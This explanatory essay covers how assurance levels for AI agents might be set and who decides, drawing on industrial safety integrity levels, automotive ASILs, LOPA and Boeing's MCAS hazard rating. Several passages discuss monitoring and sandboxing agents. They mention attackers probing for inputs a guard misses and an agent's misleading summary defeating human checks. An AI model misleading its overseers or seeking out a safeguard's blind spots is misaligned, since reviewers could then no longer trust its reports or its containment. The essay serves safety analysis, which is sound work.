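# How assurance levels for AI agents should be assigned, and who should decide

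## What an assurance level is, and the four decisions behind it

An assurance level is a step on a scale of how much evidence and scrutiny a system gets, or must get, before people rely on it. Engineers of chemical plants, cars and aircraft have used such scales for decades, as have governments that buy secure computer equipment. Lawmakers, auditors and certifiers now apply the same idea to artificial intelligence. For AI agents, which carry out tasks on other computer systems as well as answering questions, it is still unsettled which properties should set an agent's level, who should assign the level, who should check the evidence, and who should have the power to overrule.

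### Hazard, risk, assurance, scope and certification

Safety engineers use several ordinary words in a narrow sense. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the chance that the harm happens, which most schemes combine with how bad it would be. *Hazard and Risk*, a guidance page from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), gives the example of water spilled in a room. The water is the hazard. If a barrier blocks the doorway, the hazard remains, but the risk is very small because nobody can walk through the water. HSA grades risk by how much harm a hazard could do, how often people are exposed to it and how many people are exposed. Airborne asbestos always ranks high, because a single exposure may cause a fatal lung disease, while a short spell at a computer screen ranks very low. Risk parameters are the properties that someone scores in this way to arrive at a grade.

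Assurance is justified confidence, resting on evidence, that a system does what somebody claims for it. Someone who pays a mechanic to inspect a used car before buying it is paying for assurance. The inspection gives the buyer better grounds for believing the seller, or for walking away, but it does not improve the car. *Systems and software engineering* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-or-false statement about a defined property, under stated conditions and for a stated time. "This car is safe" does not qualify because it leaves all of these unspecified, while "For the next year, on a dry road, these brakes will stop the car within 30 metres from 60 km/h" comes close. "This agent is safe" fails for the same reason, so anyone who receives an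 assurance about an agent has to ask which claim it supports.

Scope is the part of a system, its configuration and its uses that an assessment covers. The results don't extend to anything that wasn't assessed, and they may no longer apply once the system changes, which happens easily with agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) assesses one specific configuration of model, harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools), tools, credentials and environment, which one institution operates for one purpose. On this view, an agent with new credentials is a different thing to assess.

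*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, uses the term "abstraction error" for what happens when people forget an audit's scope and draw a wrong conclusion about the whole from a correct finding about one part. The auditor may have seen the best-behaved product but never an internal tool with broader permissions, or the company may have later enabled a new tool or loosened a filter. The error can also arise when nothing was hidden or changed, because a system built from safe parts is not reliably safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still help cause harm once a developer builds it into an agent that chains many tool calls together.

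Certification is a formal statement by a recognised examiner that a system meets published requirements. In the periodic roadworthiness test for cars, for example, the test station checks the car against a government list, whereas the used-car mechanic works for one buyer and judges by experience. Police officers and insurers who never saw the car can rely on the certificate, at least for the items on the list.

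### AI agents and what they now do unattended

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on other systems through tools, accounts or devices. A program that logs in to an airline's site, cancels a flight and files the refund claim is an agent, but a chatbot that explains how to cancel the flight is not. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the term has no widely accepted definition, and organises its own survey around five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. It also quotes OpenAI, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which defines them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). Both companies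 define agents by how they work and don't mention what they could damage, which is what a person setting an assurance level most needs to know.

Agents can now work for more than a day without a person directing them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 1,000 agents spent 28.7 hours reproducing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They started from 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from an earlier proof. One agent led the other 999. No researcher steered them, though the lead got 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet access. It could exchange work with the others only through a shared code repository and database, and a classifier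 checked every command and file edit before it ran.

The Fermat agents had a very large task but a small reach, because the sandbox limited what they could affect, roughly as the barrier keeps people off the wet floor. Reach means everything that an agent's permissions, tools and network access let it affect, whatever its task. An AI office assistant that holds the password to the payroll system has a large reach even if people only ever ask it to book meeting rooms.

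### Four scales that are easy to confuse

Someone who calls an agent "level 3" may have any of four scales in mind.

A risk tier groups systems by the harm they could do. Some schemes derive the required scrutiny directly from the tier. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) increases the controls from documentation and audit logs in the lowest tier to third-party validation in the highest.

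In safety engineering, an integrity level is a grade for how dependable a protective function must be, such as the valve that relieves the pressure in a boiler before it bursts. ISO/IEC/IEEE define the term as a degree of confidence that a system meets its claim, which is close to the meaning of an assurance level, and they note that the relevant communities have not agreed on what "integrity" means here. The two levels differ in the direction of the reasoning. Engineers who set an integrity level start from a danger and work out how dependable the function must be for the remaining risk to be tolerable.

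An assurance level grades an examination, not the quality of what was examined. It depends on what evidence there is, who gathered it and what access they had. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. An excellent system can also have a low level if nobody has looked at it closely.

An autonomy level grades how much an agent does without a person directing or approving it. It does not measure skill or, in itself, harm. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a figure called the time horizon to express the difficulty of tasks. The figure is easily mistaken for the time an agent can run alone. A 50% horizon of two hours means that METR expects the agent to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The agent is typically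 several times faster than the expert on the tasks it completes.

A hypothetical AI agent in the control room of a dam reads river gauges and weather forecasts, proposes a setting for the floodgates, and moves them only after an operator presses a key. The operating company installed it last month, relying on the vendor's claims about it.

| Scale | Question | The floodgate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tier | How bad could it be? | High: a wrong setting could flood a town |
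| Integrity level | How dependable must the protection be? | High, for the interlock that stops the gates from opening too far |
| Assurance level | How hard did anyone look? | Low: nobody outside the vendor has tested it |
| Autonomy level | How much does it do alone? | Low: a person approves every movement |

By contrast, the Fermat agents had a great deal of autonomy but would sit in a low risk tier because they had no network to act on. That low tier depends heavily on the sandbox, though. Martin warns that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents, so the experimenters added monitoring to the sandboxing. When a system is in a low tier because of a barrier, the barrier itself needs a high integrity level.

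### Why schemes use levels at all

Scrutiny takes money, time and scarce expertise, and nobody can examine every system thoroughly. Levels ration it by expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that a review costs *c* and lowers the probability of an accident of size *H* by Δ*p*. The review pays for itself when

Δ*p* × *H* > *c*.

A review that costs $50,000 and lowers the chance of an accident from 2% to 1% is worth having if the accident would cost $10 million, because it saves $100,000 on average. If the accident would cost $1 million, the review saves only $10,000 on average, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

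ISO/IEC/IEEE similarly say that the more people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds for confidence they demand, especially if the system is complex, new or based on technology with a history of problems, such as software. *Frontier AI Auditing* weighs the cost of an audit against the harm an error in it could cause. It adds that deeper audits may be appropriate where a company has strong incentives to cut corners, because a light audit can catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch deliberate deception. The benefit of a review, Δ*p*, therefore depends partly on whether the party under review is trying to defeat it.

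This arithmetic doesn't require discrete levels, and in principle an authority could set a separate amount of scrutiny for every system. Levels are convenient because a buyer can write one into a contract and the examiner knows what work it implies. But a developer whose system falls just above the boundary between two levels can avoid a lot of work by slightly changing how the system is described. Every scheme is also somewhat circular, because scrutiny should help establish the probability and size of the harm, yet somebody has to estimate both beforehand to decide how much scrutiny to order. That early estimate often rests on the developer's own description.

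### Who decides what

Every scheme allocates four decisions: who writes the table, who places a given system in it, who examines the evidence, and who can overrule. One organisation may make several or all of them.

The table lists the levels, the properties that lead to each one, and the work each one requires. ISO/IEC/IEEE call whoever writes the table the "integrity level definition authority". A companion standard (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2023) lists industry and professional organisations, standards organisations and government agencies as examples of who might fill the role. The government fills it for roadworthiness tests, and may require buses to be tested more often than private cars.

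An agent is harder to place in such a table than a vehicle. Few owners could pass off a bus as a private car, but the knowledge needed to place an agent is split between two parties. The developer, the organisation that builds the agent, knows how it behaved in testing, and the deployer, the organisation that puts it to work, knows which accounts and permissions it will have. If a software company sells a customer-service agent to a bank and the bank then lets it issue refunds, neither may know everything needed to place it. In self-classification, the developer or user of a system decides its tier, or decides whether a rule applies to it at all. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary has terms for the party that defines the levels and the party that certifies compliance, but none for the party that assigns a system to a level. The 2023 standard includes developers among the users of integrity levels.

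In the same vocabulary, the examiner of the evidence is the "integrity level assurance authority", an independent person or organisation that certifies compliance with the requirements for a level. Not every scheme has an independent examiner. An examiner may work for the developer or for a firm that the developer chose and pays, and may see anything from a few documents to the whole system.

The power to overrule comes closest to what ISO/IEC/IEEE call the approval authority. The buyer often holds it in a sale between two parties, and a government body or its agent may hold it where the law regulates the product. A single party develops an off-the-shelf product before any particular buyer appears, so the buyer has reason to ask how independent the approval was. Different bodies may also hold different parts of this power. One may be able to reject the tier a developer chose, another to refuse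 a certificate, and a third to take a system out of use later, as a police officer can order a car with bald tyres off the road even if its certificate is recent.

Three complaints recur about schemes of this kind. First, the party being examined can leave out the dangerous part if it declares its own scope. Second, it can describe, split or configure a system so that it lands in a lower tier without becoming less dangerous, which is called tier gaming. Third, the higher levels can be so expensive and slow that small developers cannot afford them and large ones look for a way around them.

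## Safety integrity levels in industrial plants and cars

IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. Industries have adapted it, for instance as IEC 61511 for process plants such as refineries and as ISO 26262 for cars, and all three standards use integrity levels.

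### A level for one safety function

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, which apply to individual safety functions. At a fuel depot, one such function might be to shut the inlet valve before a storage tank overflows. This requires a sensor in the tank, a logic unit that reads the sensor, and the valve. The function's level covers all three together. *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*, by the equipment maker Omron, reproduces IEC's explanation that a level is "a property of a safety function rather than of a system".

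Engineers call each occasion on which the function has to act a demand. For functions that rarely have to act, the level sets a range for the probability of failing on demand:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
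| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A SIL 2 overfill valve may fail to close in at most one in a hundred cases when the tank is about to overflow. The table applies to functions that are needed no more than once a year. For functions that act more often or run continuously, IEC 61508 instead limits the rate of dangerous failures. The limit ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour at SIL 1 and falls with each level, reaching 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour at SIL 4.

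Even so, suppliers often attach the level to a product. In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, a paper from around 2000, Redmill objects to phrases such as "a SIL 3 pump" because safety depends on where and how somebody uses the pump. A level also leaves out properties that may matter more than reliability. Redmill describes an air traffic control system that crashed in a routine test after a momentary loss of power and took about an hour to recover, while controllers had only an antiquated radio to reach pilots. That system needed fast recovery, which a SIL does not measure.

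IEC uses a separate term for parts. According to Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, a part's "SIL capability" is the highest level that anyone may claim for a function that uses it. The maker establishes this capability by following the design rules for that level or by showing a sufficient record of use. IEC's text in Omron's *Suppliers are quoting that their products conform to IEC 61508* explains that a function built entirely from suitable parts may still miss its level, for example because somebody installed one of them wrongly. The distinction is sound, but buyers often miss it. In *Where are your SIL assessments now?*, the process safety consultant Fearnley reports meeting many project and site staff who believe that buying SIL-rated parts is enough.

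### How a plant arrives at the level

IEC 61508 does not prescribe a level for any particular application, according to Omron's *How Do The Requirements Of IEC 61508 Change*. The company that runs the plant has to compare the risk without the safety function to the risk it is prepared to tolerate. If the risk without the function is 500 times the tolerable risk, the function must cut the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail on at most one demand in 500. *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination*, by Torres-Echeverria, compares two methods that oil and gas companies widely use for this.

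A risk graph is a decision tree with four parameters. The analysts choose a class for each one and follow the branches to a level. The American version of IEC 61511 gives an example of how to put numbers on the classes:

| Parameter | Question | Example classes |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | How many people would the event kill or seriously injure? | Four, from minor injury to more than one expected death |
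| Exposure | How often is somebody in the danger zone? | Less than 10% of the time, or more |
| Avoidance | Could people still escape if the function failed? | Yes, if they get a warning, have an independent way to shut down or escape, and have enough time; otherwise no |
| Demand rate | How often would the event occur without the function? | Three, a factor of ten apart |

In that graph, one step down in the demand rate lowers the result by one level.

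Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) makes the arithmetic visible. The analyst takes the frequency of whatever starts the accident and multiplies it by the probability that each existing safeguard fails, and by the probability that somebody is there to be hurt. Suppose that something goes wrong with the filling of a tank once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm should prompt an operator to stop the pump, but this fails one time in ten. Somebody is close enough to be killed 10% of the time. To keep the sum short, assume that an overflow always ignites and always kills anyone nearby. Without an automatic valve, the depot can expect

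0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 fatal accidents a year.

If the company tolerates a frequency of 0.000002 a year, the valve's probability of failure can be at most 0.000002 ÷ 0.001 = 0.002, which is SIL 2. Assuming instead that somebody is always present is enough to raise the requirement to SIL 3, because the expected frequency rises from 0.001 to 0.01 a year and the valve's probability of failure can then be at most 0.0002.

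Fearnley explains that analysts easily get this assumption wrong. Before shutting down a unit, control room staff often send an operator to check that the alarm is genuine, which puts a person in the danger zone just as the accident develops. An analyst who takes credit for the alarm therefore cannot also take credit for people being present only 10% of the time. Site visits show that other assumptions are wrong too. Companies that claimed to restrict access to a dangerous area had sometimes only drawn a line on the ground, and staff were storing spare equipment beyond it. One team wanted credit for operators who would press a compressor's emergency stop when an alarm sounded. Fearnley had the team phone the control room, where staff admitted that they would send someone to look and then wait for the automatic trip, because a restart took 24 hours and a lot of work.

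### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

ISO 26262 grades the hazards of a car's electrical and electronic systems in four automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. Below ASIL A stands QM, for quality management, which means that the standard adds no requirements to ordinary quality control. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, reproduce the table that turns three ratings into a level. Treating the class numbers as points makes it easy to remember:

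| Points | Severity | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries | A few times a year | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Suppose a fault in the power steering could pull a car into oncoming traffic. The injuries could be fatal (3), drivers meet oncoming traffic on almost every drive (4), and few could hold the car straight (3), so the hazard is rated ASIL D. If the engineers limit the force of the steering motor so that more than 90% of drivers can hold the car straight, the total falls to 9 and the rating to ASIL C.

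Unlike the risk graph's avoidance parameter, controllability relies mainly on the driver, who is always in the car and usually paying attention. Khastgir and colleagues note that the argument changes for a self-driving vehicle, because nobody is there to take over.

Engineers can also split a requirement between two parts of the design, which ISO 26262 calls decomposition. An ASIL D requirement may become two ASIL B requirements, or one at C and one at A. If A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two new levels must add up to the original. Each part must be able to meet the safety requirement by itself, and the two must be independent enough that neither a shared cause nor a failure spreading from one to the other disables both. Two identical copies of a program do not normally qualify, because a bug in one is also in the other. Engineers must still test the combined system to the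 original level.

Combining two parts with lower SILs may be cheaper than using one part with a higher SIL, but people tend to forget the conditions for doing so. Redmill recalls hearing "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3" from somebody working under IEC 61508. The rule came from a different standard, the British Defence Standard 00-56, which allowed two independent SIL 3 components to provide a SIL 4 function only under strict rules and only if the element that combined them was itself SIL 4.

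### Who sets the tolerable risk

In the tank example, the company set the tolerable frequency, as companies do in practice. Fearnley has mostly seen corporate targets between one death in 100,000 years and one in a million years. The looser target would require SIL 1 for the tank's valve and the stricter one SIL 2, so two companies with identical tanks could specify different levels of protection.

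Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 studies that operators of British fuel depots had submitted to the national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The operators submitted them after the Buncefield disaster of 2005, in which an overflowing petrol tank caused a huge explosion. Thirteen studies used a target of one in a million years, but several did not make clear what the target covered. Two used looser targets for accidents that could kill more than one person, which the reviewers considered inappropriate.

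Supporters of the system can answer that the company's target does not decide the matter alone. British law also requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, so a company that meets its own target must still make cheap improvements. IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022) likewise accepts that other considerations can override the quantitative logic "in many cases and for good reasons". These safeguards make the result more defensible only if somebody outside the company can see the target and the reasons for any override. LOPA states the target explicitly, while in a risk graph it is implicit in the definitions of the classes.

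A risk graph has no definite meaning until someone calibrates it to a tolerable risk. Fearnley has met equipment suppliers who used a standard graph to conclude that a machine needed one SIL 1 trip, without knowing where the customer would install it or how many people worked nearby. In *Safety integrity level (SIL) versus full quantitative risk value*, Fuchs and Zajicek tested whether any calibration could make the example graph in IEC 61508 fully consistent. They simulated 130,321 ways of spacing the graph's four scales and compared the resulting levels with the underlying risks. In every case, the ranges of risk for at least two levels overlapped, so a smaller risk could receive a higher level than a larger one.

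Many of those spacings were extreme, as Fuchs and Zajicek concede, and IEC offers its graphs only as examples. De Salis, a chemical engineering author whose work Torres-Echeverria reviews, argues that a well-designed and calibrated graph can match LOPA. Other engineers use the graph as a cautious first screen and reserve LOPA for the functions that need a level. Both replies are reasonable, though calibrating a graph well takes much of the effort it was supposed to save. Primatech's *Use of Risk Matrices and Risk Graphs for SIL Determination* points out that even a well-calibrated graph covers only one scenario at a time and cannot show whether the risk of the whole plant is acceptable.

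### Rigour in place of a failure rate

Hardware wears out, and engineers can estimate how often it will fail from the records of similar parts. Software faults are systematic, meaning that they are mistakes in the specification or the code and cause the same failure whenever the triggering conditions recur. Testing can't establish that software has a very low failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails dangerously less than once in 10⁸ hours, the minimum for SIL 4 in continuous operation, testers would have to run it for about 3 × 10⁸ hours, or 34,000 years, without a dangerous failure.

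For software, the level therefore determines how carefully developers must work. Even SIL 1 requires documented processes, thorough verification and independent assessment, and higher levels add stricter methods. Redmill repeats a warning from Hamilton and Rees that developers can follow the process for a SIL and wrongly conclude that the product has achieved it. The process produces evidence, but usually not enough to show that the failure rate is as low as the level requires.

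Redmill nevertheless regards the levels as useful, since careful development does increase confidence and somebody has to decide how much care to pay for. Standards writers also kept the numbers as common reference points, hoping that better measurement would one day make them testable. This is a persuasive case for using the levels to allocate effort, but it gives a buyer no grounds for reading a SIL on software as a measured probability.

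### How far analysts disagree

Khastgir and colleagues asked 12 functional safety practitioners from North America and Europe to rate two hazards of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h: hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and braking without reason. The participants worked in three groups of four over four 25-minute rounds, and some changed groups after the first and third rounds. In round one, the groups rated the collision from ASIL A to ASIL C and the braking from QM to ASIL B. In round two, two groups rated the collision ASIL C, while the third rated it QM, which would have exempted it from the standard.

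The researchers then gave the groups rules for rating severity and controllability from quantities such as speed and distance. In round three the groups still reached three different levels for each hazard. In round four they all rated the braking ASIL A, though they disagreed about its severity, and their ratings of the collision still differed by up to two levels. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest class, but the groups disagreed widely about exposure too.

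Twelve people rated an unusual vehicle from a short description, so their ratings cannot establish how much engineers working on an ordinary car would disagree. The researchers also attribute some of the spread to the rules, which they had shortened for the workshop, so participants filled the gaps with different assumptions. They plan to write fuller rules with worked examples, but even if those rules produce agreement, a team could still agree on the wrong level.

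The fuel depot studies show a similar spread in real submissions. Analysts put the probability that spilled fuel would ignite at between 0.03 and 0.9. Their estimates of how often a fatal accident would occur without any safeguards ranged from about two in ten million years to one in 26 years. Sites and fuels differed, so part of this spread reflects real differences, and HSE does not endorse the figures. But Chambers and colleagues also found plain errors. Several analysts counted low staffing more than once, first as a smaller chance that anyone was nearby and again as a smaller chance of a death. One company multiplied its risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Neither is a valid factor in LOPA, and together they cut the estimated risk tenfold, a whole SIL. Only one of the 15 studies included a check of how much its result depended on an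 assumption.

Eleven of the 15 nonetheless ended with SIL 2, and the reviewers approved of the generally cautious recommendations. British regulators and industry also published *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, with more than 40 pages of guidance on using LOPA for tank overflows. Outside review made a difference in at least one case, where a company had submitted little more than a spreadsheet and recommended no further protection. The reviewers judged that SIL 1 or higher was needed, and HSE staff reported that the company had since decided to install a SIL 2 system.

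### What one step costs

Raising a function by one level can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to work that Torres-Echeverria cites. At $30,000 each, rating all 200 functions in a plant one level too high would waste $6 million. Defenders of LOPA say that a more careful analysis pays for itself because risk graphs tend to set levels too high.

The same cost gives companies a reason to rate functions too low. Khastgir and colleagues write that the car industry always feels a pull towards lower ASILs, because higher ones demand much more work. At ASIL C and D, ISO 26262 highly recommends that developers test the finished code against the model they derived it from. The standards counter this pull by calling for an independent assessor. Under IEC 61508, an independent person may be enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 requires an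 assessor from outside the developers' department, who may still work for the same company. But the level determines how independent the assessor must be, so a company that rates a function too low saves on engineering and also gets a less independent check.

### AI in and around safety functions

ISO and IEC have begun to extend this system to AI. Their 2024 technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, has the same scope, according to BSI, the British standards body. TS 22440 is unfinished, and ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of its third part, a collection of examples, in April 2026.

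The two documents keep SIL 1 to 4 and add two ways to classify AI. The usage level describes how close the AI is to the safety function, and the technology class describes whether engineers can develop and review it with existing methods. Engineers can do this fully for class I, partly for class II and not at all for class III. A large language model seems to belong in class III, or at best class II.

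*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, so that operators understand the situation better. The paper assigns the system usage level D, which keeps the AI outside the safety function. An independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic provides the protection, and established methods are enough to assess that shutdown.

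Car makers have a companion document, ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to software that estimates a battery's charge. The conventional parts stay under ISO 26262, and the AI system gets its own safety requirements. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes decomposition for AI that can give wrong outputs without an error signal. A simpler monitor, which engineers can verify, watches the AI and puts the car into a safe state when it detects a failure. This works only if the monitor recognises the failure and a safe state is available, such as stopping at the roadside.

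### What carries over to agents

For AI agents, the most useful practice to borrow is grading a protection in its setting. Calling an agent "SIL 2" would mean as little as calling a pump "SIL 3". But suppose that, at the bank whose customer-service agent can issue refunds, the payment system rejects any refund above $500 unless an employee approves it. That rejection is a safety function with a definite task. If ordinary code enforces the limit and the agent cannot change that code, engineers can assess the limit much as they would assess the shutdown in the hydrogen design.

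The rules on independence also apply to AI agents. Fearnley has seen analysts count an alarm, the operator's response to it and an automatic action as three layers of protection, although all three relied on one instrument. A bank might have a second copy of the agent's model and an employee check each refund from the agent's own summary. Counting them as two further layers would be the same mistake, because a misleading summary could make both checks fail.

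Agents are easier to test in one respect, because a company can run thousands of trials in a short time. About 3,000 independent trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that a guard fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, the threshold for SIL 3. But the result holds only for demands like those in the trials. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests three measurements that could serve as evidence in a functional safety analysis: how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation, and whether people can interrupt it.

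Above all, agents lack a known demand rate. A depot can count its deliveries and look up how often level gauges fail. Nobody has comparable records of how often a newly deployed agent will attempt something harmful, and that rate depends on the model, the tasks, the users and the permissions, any of which may change within a week. Suppose a guard misses one harmful refund in 500, the same failure probability as the SIL 2 valve in the tank example. If the agent attempts one such refund a year, the bank can expect one loss every 500 years. If the bank runs 1,000 copies and each makes one attempt a week, it can expect 104 losses a year with the same guard.

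IEC 61508 uses failures per hour when demands are frequent, but somebody has to notice that they are. Fearnley found a plant where a trip meant as a last resort acted almost weekly, so it was really controlling the process. Attackers, unlike fuel tanks, can also search for the conditions under which a safeguard fails. A fraudster who finds a request that the guard misses can send it repeatedly, and the average of one in 500 no longer applies.

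ISO 26262 treats exposure as a fact about roads and drivers, but a self-driving car's own decisions affect which situations it gets into. *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, by Warg, Skoglund and colleagues, therefore proposes setting a maximum frequency for each class of harm in advance and deriving the safety requirements from those limits. An AI agent also chooses many of its own situations, so limits on outcomes may suit it better than estimates of exposure. Someone would still need to find out whether the agent stays within those limits.

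In the meantime, the level could be set by severity, as in some older schemes. Redmill describes early guidelines for car software that set the level by how badly a failure would affect control of the vehicle, without a demand rate. Defence Standard 00-56 based the level of the first or only protective function on the severity of the accident, and aircraft engineers likewise grade software by the worst effect of its failure. A bank could grade the guard on its refund agent by the largest loss the agent could cause, then revise the level once its logs showed how often the guard had to act. The bank would overspend on some guards that rarely have to act. It would also need a complete list of the agent's accounts and permissions, since the worst loss could come through one that was left out.

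## The Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard classified too low

Grading by severity removes the need for a demand rate, but somebody still has to judge the severity correctly. Boeing rated the failure of one flight-control function on its 737 MAX as only moderately severe. That function contributed to two crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board.

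### From severity to rigour

Engineers at an aircraft manufacturer list the ways in which each function could fail and put every such failure condition into one of five classes. The class caps the probability of the failure and determines how carefully they must develop the software:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
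| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Reduced control or a much heavier workload for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| No effect | None on safety | No limit | E |

The software levels come from DO-178C, published by RTCA, a US standards body for aviation electronics. The standard sets 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. The number of objectives that somebody other than the author must verify falls faster, from 30 at Level A to five at Level C. Testing also becomes less demanding. Suppose a program acts only if the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. At Level C, testers must run every statement of the code at least once. At Level A, they must also show that each of the two conditions can change the outcome by itself.

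These checks compare the code with its requirements, so they are unlikely to reveal that a requirement is itself dangerous. The design has to protect against that. Under guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, no single failure should cause a catastrophe, so a function that could destroy the aircraft needs a backup or another safeguard.

### A rating that assumed a rescue

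The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brings the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. After the crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reviewed Boeing's hazard assessment. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would move the stabiliser to its limit by mistake, and rated that hazard "major" in normal flight.

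Boeing reasoned that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the control column getting heavier, and that they could hold the nose up with the column or the trim switches. If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing expected them to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure and cut the power to its motor. The rating therefore measured the severity of the failure after the pilots had responded correctly, although the same failure could destroy the aircraft if they did not.

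Boeing also assumed that they would be quick. FAA guidance had test pilots wait three seconds after recognising a malfunction before they reacted, and often allowed one second for recognising it. After the crashes, the FAA convened an international team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how the four seconds became a design assumption about airline pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so before the pilot responded it would move

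0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which a pilot was supposed to overcome without difficulty.

The team found no studies that supported the four-second figure. In a NASA experiment, airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) cites Boeing documents showing that, in a simulator in November 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". The documents gave about four seconds as the typical response. But thousands of pilots fly an airliner model, so the slow responses matter more than the typical one.

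Boeing's simulator tests also left out most of the effects of a real failure. Engineers moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating a cause. In flight, a sensor that wrongly reported a steep angle would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It would also trigger alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered the combined effect of these alerts on the pilots.

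Boeing rated an MCAS failure in less common flight conditions "hazardous", which requires a probability of 10⁻⁷ or less. It assumed that the aircraft would be in those conditions only a thousandth of the time, so MCAS itself could fail with a probability of up to 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 10⁻³ factor came from guidance on choosing test flights and was not a standard way to meet the safety requirement.

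### Four times the authority

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It acted only when both the wing angle and the G-force were high, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a version of MCAS that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. This version had to work at ordinary G-forces, so a faulty angle reading was enough to trigger it. One of the managers, the chief project engineer, later told the House committee that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on a single angle sensor.

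Raising the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made the pilots' response time matter far more. At 0.27 degrees a second, the movement would stop after about two seconds under the old limit, before Boeing expected any pilot to react, but would continue for about nine seconds under the new one. MCAS could also act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it, for as long as the sensor kept indicating a steep angle.

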